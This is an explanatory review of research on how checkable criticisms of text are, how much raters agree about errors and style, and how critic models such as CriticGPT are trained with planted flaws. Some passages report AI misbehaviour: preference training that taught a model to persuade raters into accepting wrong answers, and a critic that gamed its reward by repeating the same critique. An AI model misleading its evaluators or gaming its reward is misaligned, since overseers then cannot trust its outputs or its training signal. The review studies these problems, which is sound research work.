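In machine translation, whether a reader can check a criticism can depend on having the source text. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a common scheme for marking errors in translations, an accuracy error is a mismatch with the original, so a reader needs both texts to confirm it. A misspelling counts as a fluency error, and a reader can see it in the translation alone. Complaints about style may be matters of preference even when the reader has both texts.

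A reference answer can make nearly every complaint checkable, including complaints that don't identify a flaw. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, annotated problems in 297 model outputs by comparing them with reference answers. Of the 22 problems they recorded for biomedical questions, 12 were answers that didn't match the reference word for word, and six were answers that gave a different list or used a different formulation. Anyone with the reference can confirm these differences, but an answer can be worded differently and still be correct. The researchers included these cases because they were also looking for faults in the automatic scoring.

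The table sets the figures side by side. The last column is an estimate from the categories, not a result that the researchers reported.

| Text | Source | Items sorted | Main categories | Checkable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of one aspect of a passage | Saunders and colleagues | 78 complaints | Coverage 53%, accuracy 35%, coherence 13% | 46%, or 87% if every omission counts |
| Fiction and creative non-fiction | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 8,035 edits | Wording 28%, sentence structure 20%, exposition 18%, cliché 17% | Less than 17%, plus some errors of grammar and wording |
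| Reviews of machine-learning papers | Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | 800 claims | Objective 55.5%, subjective 44.5% | Up to about 55% |
| Answers to biomedical questions | Chirkova and colleagues | 22 problems | Difference from the reference answer 82% | At least 82%, including harmless differences |

The rows count different units, which affects the share of criticism that can be checked. For example, the complaint that the bridge summary should have mentioned the second bridge is one judgment call if counted whole. A researcher could also split it into three claims: that the news item mentions a second bridge, that the summary doesn't, and that readers needed to know. The first two can be checked, so the checkable share rises from zero to 67% even though the complaint is the same. Studies that split complaints finely will therefore tend to report higher shares.

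In *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), annotators scored how objective each weakness in a review was, rather than strictly dividing objective from subjective. One rating is for weaknesses that depend almost entirely on objective observations, and another is for those that also include some subjective interpretation. This keeps each complaint whole, but a middle score doesn't show readers which part to check.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) also kept complaints whole but had experts judge them in stages. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. They decided whether each criticism was correct, then judged the significance of the correct ones, and then judged whether those with at least some significance came with enough evidence. Criticisms by GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, met the combined standard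 60% of the time, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. These figures rest on expert judgment, and an expert may call a criticism correct even when there is no fixed way to check it.

One of the AI criticisms in that study combines checkable facts with a judgment. The critic complained that a paper's program for simulating molecules could fail during a key calculation. It quoted the line of code, pointed out that it had no safeguard, and cited a warning in the software's documentation. A reader can confirm all of this and run the code to see whether it fails. The critic also called the problem "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail". That depends on how often the failure would occur in real use and how much it would matter, which the quoted line doesn't show. A rater who has just confirmed several facts may accept the judgment along with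 them.

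## Do readers agree more about errors than about style?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that readers agree more about errors than about style. More agreement about errors would make sense because readers can check a fact, such as the year a bridge closed, in a way they can't check whether an opening is dull. Readers do agree very closely when a source states the answer almost word for word, but they agree much less about errors they have to notice for themselves. Trained readers can also agree about an essay's persuasiveness as well as they do about its grammar. The results depend partly on the agreement statistic, because two common ones can give very different scores to the same pair of readers.

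### Correcting for chance

Suppose two editors read the same 100 texts and flag those they think contain a factual error. Each flags ten, but only two texts appear on both lists. The editors agree on those two and on the 82 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 84%. That is only two points higher than the 82% they would average if each picked ten texts at random.

Agreement statistics correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

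agreement statistic = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Saunders and colleagues reported 75% agreement when raters compared critiques. Chance agreement there is 50%, so 75% becomes 0.5 on this scale.

The statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each reader's own rate of flagging. Each editor flags 10% of the texts, so by chance both would flag a text 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

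Gwet's AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average rate of flagging. The reasoning is that readers guess only about hard cases, and that few cases were probably hard if nearly all the answers are yes or nearly all are no. Here chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.80.

The table compares this case with one in which the flaw is common and the editors disagree about just as many texts.

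| | Rare flaw | Common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Texts each editor flags | 10 | 50 |
| Texts both flag | 2 | 42 |
| Texts only one flags | 16 | 16 |
| Texts neither flags | 82 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 82% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.11** | **0.68** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 18% | 50% |
| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.80** | **0.68** |

A low kappa can mean that readers can't recognise a flaw, or that they had few chances to show that they can. AC1 has the opposite weakness, because a high value for a rare flaw may show little more than that the flaw is rare. In the first column, the editors flagged 18 texts between them and agreed on only two of those, yet AC1 is 0.80. If they had flagged texts at random and overlapped on only one, it would still be 0.78. Both statistics measure only agreement, so neither shows whether the editors were right.

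### Three copy-editors and seven kinds of fault

The most direct comparison of errors with style comes from Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI-generated text. The researchers asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and reduced the answers to seven codes:

- factuality, for incorrect or misleading claims;
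- bias, for a one-sided view or a missing point of view;
- density, for many words that carry little information;
- relevance, for material that doesn't serve the text's purpose;
- coherence, for poor organisation or inconsistency;
- tone, for unnatural, wordy or badly pitched language;
- structure, for repetition and formulaic patterns.

Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, highlighted bad passages and gave each one or more codes. To measure agreement, the researchers had all three work on the same 45 news articles and ten short answers to search queries. The editors had already had three rounds of guided discussion about how to use the codes.

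| Code | Texts with the code | AC1 | AC1 if editors used the code at random | Kappa, all three editors | Kappa, first and second editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 31% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 33% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Density | 49% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Coherence | 51% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Relevance | 69% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Tone | 71% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
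| Structure | 75% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The AC1 scores follow the expected order, with factual errors at the top and tone and structure near the bottom, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Shaib and colleagues treat scores above 0.5 as dependable, yet AC1 also falls steadily as the codes become more common, which the formula would produce even if the editors had no shared ability to identify the flaws.

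The column for random use is a rough estimate, not a published result. It assumes that a text counts towards the percentage if any of the three editors used the code on it, which best fits the other figures, and that all three used each code equally often. On those assumptions, editors who applied the codes at random would have scored almost the same. The gap in AC1 between factuality and tone is therefore very weak evidence that editors agree more about facts.

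Agreement looks weaker when measured by kappa, which is 0.18 or lower for every code and only 0.01 higher for factuality than for density and relevance. But these are averages, and agreement varied widely between pairs of editors. The first and second editors reached 0.51 on factuality and only 0.02 on tone, with most of the other codes in a plausible order between them. The third editor highlighted about ten passages per text, while the other two highlighted about five and three, and barely agreed with either of them about factual errors (0.01 and 0.02). Shaib and colleagues attribute the differences to editing style.

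Agreement does follow the expected order, but only between two people who worked in similar ways, and on only 55 texts. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. AC1 for structure is 0.15 over all the texts but 0.51 over the news articles alone, even though news articles made up most of the sample.

The editors seem to have agreed more about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted in the news articles overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. These percentages aren't comparable with the kappas because they aren't corrected for chance, and an editor who highlights a lot will overlap with almost anyone. But an earlier trial with five editors also suggests this pattern, since most of their disagreements were about what the codes meant and how many to apply, and fewer were about which passages were bad. Similarly, three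 writers all wanted to change the simile "like an unsolvable riddle" but labelled their reasons differently.

Before highlighting anything, each editor also said whether the text as a whole was slop. Kappa for this verdict ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, so the editors agreed about as often as expected by chance. They apparently disagreed because they gave different weights to the same faults. The first editor's verdicts were associated with low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias, while the second editor's were clearly associated only with low density.

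### Looking up an answer and noticing an error

People agree much more when they know what to look for and a source contains it. For *MAPLE* (2026), a dataset of summaries of medical trials, annotators picked out the sentences in each article about a given aspect of the trial. For funding, registration and blinding (whether people in the trial knew who was getting which treatment), kappa was at least 0.93 on the 20 articles that two people annotated. Articles usually report these in nearly the same words.

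Kappa was only 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment that the new one was tested against. Some trials combine several treatments, and their reports don't always make clear which belong to the comparison. The researchers attribute the low score to this ambiguity, which makes answers harder to check against the reports, and not to careless annotators.

Critics of a text have a harder job, because nobody tells them which error to look for. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) provides some evidence of how much difference this makes. Audio description is narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what is happening on screen. One professional describer marked errors in German scripts and another in Italian scripts, using 24 tags. With only one person per language, the study couldn't measure agreement between people. Each describer instead marked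 90 of the descriptions twice, and the kappas measure how well that person's two sets of tags matched.

Consistency was fairly good for some faults of language. The Italian describer's kappa was 0.56 for the tag "ungrammatical/not fluent". (The researchers also quote 0.72 for this tag, but their detailed results show that this is an F1 score, a measure of overlap that doesn't correct for chance.) Kappa was 0.66 for phrases that sounded like literal translations from English.

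At the other end, the German describer's kappa was 0.04 for "contextual gap", a tag for descriptions that leave out a step. In the researchers' example, Paul is talking in front of a car, and in the next description he closes the door and leans back, with no mention of him getting in. Whether that confuses a viewer is a judgment call, so a low score is no surprise. But the describer used the tag only 16 times over both rounds, too few for a reliable figure.

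The tag "wrong action" fits the expected order less well. It covers plain errors, such as saying that a man walks down the street when he is running. Anyone can check these against the film, but kappa was 0.26 in Italian and 0.45 in German. Kappa was higher, at 0.63, for the tag for a wrongly identified object. Since each describer was the only judge, differences in taste between people can't explain the low scores. More likely, the describers sometimes missed an error on one of the two viewings, or changed their minds about which tag fitted it. If one professional can't reproduce their own list of factual errors, the lists of two professionals will probably match no better.

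Grammar shows a similar pattern. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), two annotators explained errors in 1,000 pairs of Arabic words, and their explanations matched exactly for 79% of the pairs. They disagreed more often about whether a kind of error, such as a spelling error, was present than about its specific type once both had seen it. They also agreed less as the explanations became more specific. So even where written rules exist, readers can miss an error, or may see the same one and explain it differently.

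Checkability may still make a difference. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), people rated replies to hateful posts on several qualities. They agreed most about how well a reply corrected false claims, but kappa for this was only 0.35. In a separate survey, the most subjective quality was naturalness, which one annotator found hard to judge because both replies sounded very natural. Low agreement about style can therefore result from small differences between the texts as well as from differences in taste.

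### Where readers agree about style

Experts sometimes agree quite well about qualities that can't be checked against a source. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), eight writers and writing teachers proposed ways to assess creativity, which the researchers turned into 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts, including creative-writing professors and literary agents, applied the tests to 48 short stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models of the time wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story without knowing who had written it.

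The experts' agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged 0.41 over the 14 tests. That is more than double the best average kappa of the three copy-editors, though the tasks were too different for a strict comparison. Surprisingly, the experts agreed least, at 0.27, about whether the elements of a story form a unified whole and whether it balances scenes with summary. They agreed most, at 0.66, about whether a reader would gain an original idea from it and whether it has a meaning beneath the surface.

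The choice of stories probably explains some of this. Experts found a second level of meaning in the *New Yorker* stories 89% of the time and in the models' stories between 3% and 11% of the time. The gap was narrower for unity, at 92% against 22% to 56%. Readers agree easily when one story is much better than another, as Hume argued with his example of a reader who ranks Ogilby level with Milton. It is less clear whether the experts would agree as well about two *New Yorker* stories, or about stories by current models, which are far stronger than those of 2023.

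People also share some sense of style that they would struggle to put into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one language model label texts according to a concept and a second model work out the concept from the labels. They tested about 1,200 concepts with models of different sizes. They predict that even much larger models will fail to work out some concepts, such as "comic voice", from the labels. But people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of these concepts. It is still easier to agree that a joke has a certain voice than that the voice makes it funnier, which is a judgment of quality rather than a description.

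Essay scoring is the clearest case of readers agreeing about style as much as they agree about errors. In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng (2024) collected scores for 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. Two annotators scored each essay from 1 to 4, in half-point steps, for overall quality and ten separate traits. Li and Ng measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

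| Trait | Alpha | Same score | Scores more than half a point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation | 0.64 | 52% | 10% |
| Persuasiveness of the argument | 0.66 | 52% | 10% |
| Linking words and phrases | 0.67 | 58% | 7% |
| Coherence of ideas | 0.60 | 48% | 12% |
| Overall quality | 0.76 | 59% | 5% |

Agreement on the other six traits also fell between 0.60 and 0.67. Grammar did not stand out, which suggests that checkable flaws don't produce more agreement in every setting.

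One reason is that a grammar score depends on how much the errors matter, which is a judgment call even if each error can be checked. Two annotators can notice the same missing articles and still disagree about whether the essay deserves a 2.5 or a 3. Li and Ng found that the half-point steps caused most of the small disagreements. A critique that names one error avoids this problem because it doesn't have to rate overall correctness.

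The annotators' training may be another reason. Over 30 undergraduate applicants attended a session on the scoring rules. Li and Ng hired the six whose scores for sample essays best matched the expected ones, then discussed the mistakes those six had made. This fits the common view that training raises agreement but doesn't prove it, because there are no scores from before the training and the researchers selected people who already scored as they wanted. By comparison, the copy-editors' kappas were still below 0.2 after three rounds of discussion.

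More training could settle some of the remaining disagreements by giving annotators a shared convention. One essay topic read, "The prison system is outdated. We should not punish criminals." Some annotators gave full marks for staying on topic if an essay addressed either sentence, while others required both. They eventually settled on requiring both, which presumably raised their agreement but didn't change the quality of the essays. Another group could have chosen the opposite rule and agreed just as often.

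In several of these studies, people agreed more on overall judgments than on specific ones. Li and Ng's annotators agreed more about overall quality than about any trait. The two audio describers were also more consistent in their star ratings (kappas of 0.72 and 0.80) than in any error tag with enough cases to measure. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts' counts of the tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69, although the experts often disagreed about which tests it passed. This is partly because random disagreements about single tests tend to cancel out in a total. The copy-editors' verdicts on slop are an exception. Still, these results suggest that raters who prefer the same text may not accept the same criticism of the other one. Developers who train a critic model on raters' judgments of individual complaints will probably get noisier labels than they would from overall ratings.

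### Agreement on a wrong verdict

Even high agreement about errors would not show that readers had found them. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound hesitant or authoritative, the gap between the error rates recorded by crowdworkers and those recorded by the researchers depended on the style.

| Style of the output | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
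|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative outputs were the most accurate of the three, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked at most about 60 outputs in each style, so the percentages are imprecise. But one column rises as the other falls, and random carelessness wouldn't produce that. The hesitant outputs may have contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

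In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on ten kinds of error. AC1 was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64, and highest for refusals to answer, at 0.94. Both kinds of error can be checked definitively, but the effort required affected agreement. A reader sees a refusal at once, whereas raters were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers still described 0.64 as good agreement, and a developer who saw only that figure could easily have trusted the labels.

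In another test, the researchers sometimes showed raters an output that a model had written for a different request. These outputs were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Even so, raters more often marked them as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then assume that a bad answer must contain errors. If so, raters who share a first impression could agree about errors without checking for them.

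Preference training can exploit this weakness. In the later experiment by Wen and colleagues, it led a model to produce arguments that persuaded raters to accept more wrong answers. Adding raters would not have solved the problem if the new raters found the same arguments convincing. To find a mistake that a whole group shares, researchers need a standard from outside the group, such as the source text, an answer key or an error they planted themselves.

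## Can critic models be trained to report real flaws and not quibbles?

Training can make a critic model catch more real flaws and report fewer imaginary ones, as OpenAI showed for code in 2024. For prose, researchers can plant errors, such as a wrong number or a missing sentence, and train or test critics on them. Training a critic not to quibble is harder, because someone has to decide which flaws matter.

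### Precision and recall

Suppose an essay has four real flaws. A brief critic makes two comments, each about a real flaw. A thorough critic makes ten, one for each of the four flaws and six quibbles. Precision is the share of a critic's comments that are sound. Recall is the share of the text's flaws that the critic finds. A common way to combine them is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low.

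| | Brief critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2 | 10 |
| Real flaws found, out of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Recall | 50% | 100% |
| Precision, if quibbles count as unsound | 100% | 40% |
| F1, if quibbles count as unsound | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Precision, if every true comment counts as sound | 100% | 100% |
| F1, if every true comment counts as sound | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The brief critic ranks higher if quibbles count against a critic; otherwise the thorough one does. The choice also depends on the reader's time. If each comment takes two minutes to check, the brief critic's two comments take four minutes and the thorough critic's ten take twenty, so the reader spends sixteen more minutes to learn of two more flaws.

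Very low precision can make a critic useless even if its recall is high. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used data transfer program whose project paid people to report security bugs. The project permanently ended the payments after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as real bugs below 5%. At that rate, someone has to examine more than twenty reports, on average, to find one real bug.

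Measuring a critic's precision only requires judging the comments it made, but measuring recall also requires knowing which flaws it missed, and prose rarely comes with a list of its flaws. School essays are a partial exception. In *FEANEL* (2025), each essay has a corrected version, every edit between the two versions marks an error, and each error has a severity from 1 to 5. But two good editors would correct most texts differently, so their corrections would give different lists of errors.

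One substitute is a list written by a language model. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split critiques into their smallest self-contained claims and measured recall against a reference critique by GPT-4. Human critiques averaged 3.3 claims, while the references averaged 7.0. A critique that named only the most important flaw could therefore score low on recall. Precision depends only on whether the claims are factual, so true quibbles raise it.

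An incomplete reference list also makes precision look too low. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which presents a system that critiques research papers, examined 100 of the system's comments that matched nothing on the list. The researchers judged 40 to be real limitations that the list described at a different level of detail, and another 27 to be plausible concerns that it left out. They judged only 13 to be plainly incorrect. They may have been generous because they were judging their own system, but counting all 100 comments as false alarms would clearly have been wrong.

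### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Planting a flaw guarantees that the list has at least one entry. Saunders and colleagues had tested critiques this way, using deliberately misleading summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used the idea to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that criticises code. They chose code partly because people can evaluate it more objectively, but they wanted a method that would also work for long, open-ended tasks.

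The training had four steps:

1. A contractor edited a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a program should create several separate lists. After the edit, it creates one list under several names, so changing one changes them all.
2. The contractor tried the bug on an existing critic. The critic was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
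3. The contractor compared four critiques of the edited program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any serious problem, contained a quibble or contained an invented flaw. They also rated how concise and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques that scored highly.

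CriticGPT quotes a piece of the program before commenting on it, and the researchers used this format to control the length of its critiques. A search procedure makes the critic start another quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward scores and repeats this for four rounds. From the resulting 28 critiques, it selects the one with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

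Suppose a critique with two quotations has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five has a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quotation, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9, but with a bonus of 0.3 the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6.

On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, although the human reviewers had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT reported fewer quibbles and nonexistent flaws than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. In one sample, it correctly pointed out that users could bypass a check on which files they may open. It also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything more. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent flaws.

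Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more quibbles and invented flaws. The length bonus lets a developer choose a balance between the two without retraining the critic. But McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which balance would produce the best training data for other models, because testing each setting would have required a new set of human ratings.

The planted bugs made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was thorough, contained a quibble or invented a flaw. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a planted bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human ratings produced a poor reward model. These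 critics may also have had too little training data, since most of the training set came from edited programs.

Planting bugs also had drawbacks. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than natural ones, and without the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted. The same could easily happen to a critic of essays. If contractors mostly planted wrong dates, it might stop mentioning gaps in an argument.

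Catching more bugs does not always lead to better verdicts. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that looked right, and they suspect that a single critique of each was not enough to expose the mistakes.

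### Answers that a rater had called "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data, using answers that one rater had called "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, so this is the part of the project closest to open-ended writing. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

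The comparison suggests that critiques exposed many flaws that raters had missed, but it doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to find a flaw. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, which were presumably worse than average. The researchers don't describe any such selection for the 6%. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found unaided. Even then the critic would have been useful, because people would have needed to review only a quarter of the answers.

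The reviewers may also have accepted some complaints because the critique was persuasive. In a cleaner experiment, different people would review the same answers with and without the critiques, and someone would check the reported problems independently. The published result doesn't separate factual mistakes from complaints about style, so it can't show how well CriticGPT dealt with matters of taste.

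### Planting errors in prose

The researchers' reasons for planting bugs apply at least as strongly to prose. They worried that style would sway raters, that raters would struggle to check obscure claims or notice what a critique had missed, and that many answers would contain no serious flaw.

False facts are the easiest flaws to plant. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025) describes an automatic method that starts from published fact-checks. A program replaces a number or name in the explanation with a different one from the supporting evidence, then fills in a template critique that identifies the error and gives the correct item. In the news item about the Harrow Bridge, the program might change the year of the closure from 2019 to 2004, when the county last painted the bridge. Because 2004 appears in the source,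 a critic can't find the error just by looking for numbers that don't. The training data also includes unedited explanations paired with critiques that confirm the facts, so the critic learns not to object every time.

Contradictions can be planted in much the same way, for example by changing "two cracked hangers" to "three" in one of the two places the number appears. Removing content creates a real flaw less reliably. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) took 326 short stories for *Help Me Write a Story* and damaged each in three ways: they deleted a random sentence, swapped two neighbouring sentences, or translated the story into German and back ten times. In one story, a family wants a group photograph and asks a stranger to take it. The story continues, "They obliged." Deleting the sentence about the stranger would leave "they" referring to nobody, which is a checkable flaw, but deleting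 the last sentence, which calls the picture a favourite, would only make the story end sooner.

Eight language models, all now old, gave feedback on the stories. Three people judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Feedback scored 0.58 for repairing the damage from repeated translation, but only 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. The models often made reasonable suggestions even when they missed the damage. GPT-4's suggestions scored 0.83 for improving the story and 0.59 for repairing the damage the researchers had done to it.

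Asking models for only the most important flaw produced worse feedback than the most detailed request for a list. When the researchers told models that there was one problem and asked them to name it, the feedback scored 0.44 for addressing the story's biggest issue, compared with 0.72 for the list. A list has more chances to include the biggest issue, but the single suggestions were also less likely to improve the story at all (0.58 compared with 0.75), so those models were not simply leaving out their quibbles.

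Original, undamaged stories are a poor test of whether a critic withholds criticism when there is no flaw. Raters barely agreed on whether a story that a model had called perfect was in fact perfect (Krippendorff's alpha 0.15), so a critic that suggests a change to an undamaged story may have found a real weakness. In the fact-checking data, by contrast, any correction to a correct number is an error.

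Researchers can also plant errors in the critiques. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to insert a false point into critiques of video captions or replace a correct point with a plausible wrong one. For example, a correct complaint that a man is wearing black, not white, becomes a complaint that he is wearing blue. Researchers then know which flaws are invented, which is useful for measuring precision. The method doesn't produce known quibbles, because the added points are false.

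Invented flaws need this attention even when a text is easy to check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct programs for breaking requirements nobody had stated. A critic of the bridge summary would make the same mistake if it claimed the user had asked about the second bridge.

### Planting flaws of judgment

Research proposals are a harder test, because whether a design choice is a flaw often depends on what the experiment is supposed to show. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of proposals from published machine-learning papers. One proposal in each pair describes a real experiment, and the other is the same except for an edit that introduces a flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its competitor. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes only 2% of the text.

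A language model extracted the facts of an experiment from the paper and wrote them up as a proposal. It then planned a flaw and edited the proposal to include it. Checks by language models removed pairs of original and edited proposals in which the edit didn't really change the experiment, readers would need the original paper to see the flaw, or the wording gave the edit away. The researchers also dropped pairs that were easy for several models.

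Each model saw every pair in both orders and scored a point only if it chose the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined some. The older Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of individual comparisons, but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

A critic usually has just one text. When models rated each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 did best, giving the original a higher score than the edited version 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse than when it compared the two proposals directly, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

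Models that chose the flawed proposal had often noticed the relevant detail but excused it. Some treated it as standard practice, and others took a more specific description as a sign of rigour. One model wrote that leaving certain failures out of a calculation "raises a red flag", but praised the same choice when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. Telling models that one proposal contained a planted flaw helped, and naming the type of flaw helped more. Models often had trouble deciding how much a flaw mattered, and a critic has to make that same judgement to tell a serious complaint from a quibble.

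The human check suggests that some of the planted flaws were open to dispute. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs and accepted 166 of the flaws as real and consequential. The sample contained an unusually large share of hard cases, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. In most of the rejected cases, reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. They thought it might be a reasonable alternative or a trade-off.

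Reviewers accepted only 66% of the flaws in the pairs that all three leading models in this check had failed, so some apparent failures may be defensible judgment calls. The true rate of dispute could be higher, because each pair had only one reviewer, who saw a description of the intended flaw before giving a final verdict.

### Can anyone plant a flaw of taste?

If someone edits a text to make it more formal or slow its opening, the record of that edit shows only that the wording changed. Some readers will prefer the new version, so a critic that doesn't object to the slower opening hasn't necessarily missed a flaw.

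An extreme edit, such as putting a cliché in every sentence of a good story, would avoid most of the disagreement because nearly every reader would think the result worse. But it would teach a critic very little. McAleese and colleagues wanted subtle bugs because models already catch the obvious ones. A subtle bug in code can still be undeniable once someone points it out, but in matters of taste, the subtler the edit, the more likely informed readers are to disagree about whether it did any harm.

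As a middle ground, a developer could show both versions to the intended readers and keep only the edits that, say, nine in ten disliked. That might work well for a critic that serves one magazine or one county press office. But the critic's recall would measure only how well it predicted what those readers dislike.

### Training critics without planted flaws

Developers can use existing human complaints instead of planting flaws. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that criticise two answers and then choose the better one. Training usually rewards only the choice, and with two options a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. A language model assessed the critiques by comparing them with human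 ones, so some "flawed" critiques may have made good points that the human critic hadn't mentioned.

In the researchers' example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. A model chose the first for its better structure and called both factually correct. The human critic had also preferred the first, but because the second was inaccurate in blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The model's choice was right by the human standard, but its critique missed the main complaint. (That complaint is itself partly a judgment call, since historians can disagree about how much weight to give the king's weakness.)

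Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that matched the human ones. When they rewarded recall alone, the model produced too many complaints and did worse on other tests. They switched to F1 and had another language model remove quibbles before comparing the critiques. After longer training, the model exploited another loophole by repeating the same critique many times, so they instructed the comparing model to check for repetition.

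Rewarding the model for matching human critiques improved its choices, but only slightly for stories. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.8% on a general set of comparisons from the same source as the human critiques, and from 65.4% to 65.8% on LitBench, a set of creative writing comparisons. The researchers warn that critiques from one group of people may not suit groups with different preferences, and that the method may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks with no human critiques to match.

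A different approach rewards a critique for the revision it leads to. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains critics for creative writing and research reports this way. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and a writer model revises the draft once for each critique. A judge model then gives each critique and its revision a single score from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether the revision improved that aspect of the draft. Training makes critiques that score above the average of the four more likely, and those that score below it less likely.

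Rewarding a critic for how much its feedback improves a text should discourage some quibbles, because fixing a trivial problem improves the text little. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks where a model scores the responses out of 100, revising with the trained critic's feedback raised the average score by 2.78 points. Revising without a critique raised it by 0.97, and revising with a critique of a different text raised it by 0.55, so the content of the critique mattered. Critics trained only on the quality of the critique produced a gain of 1.90.

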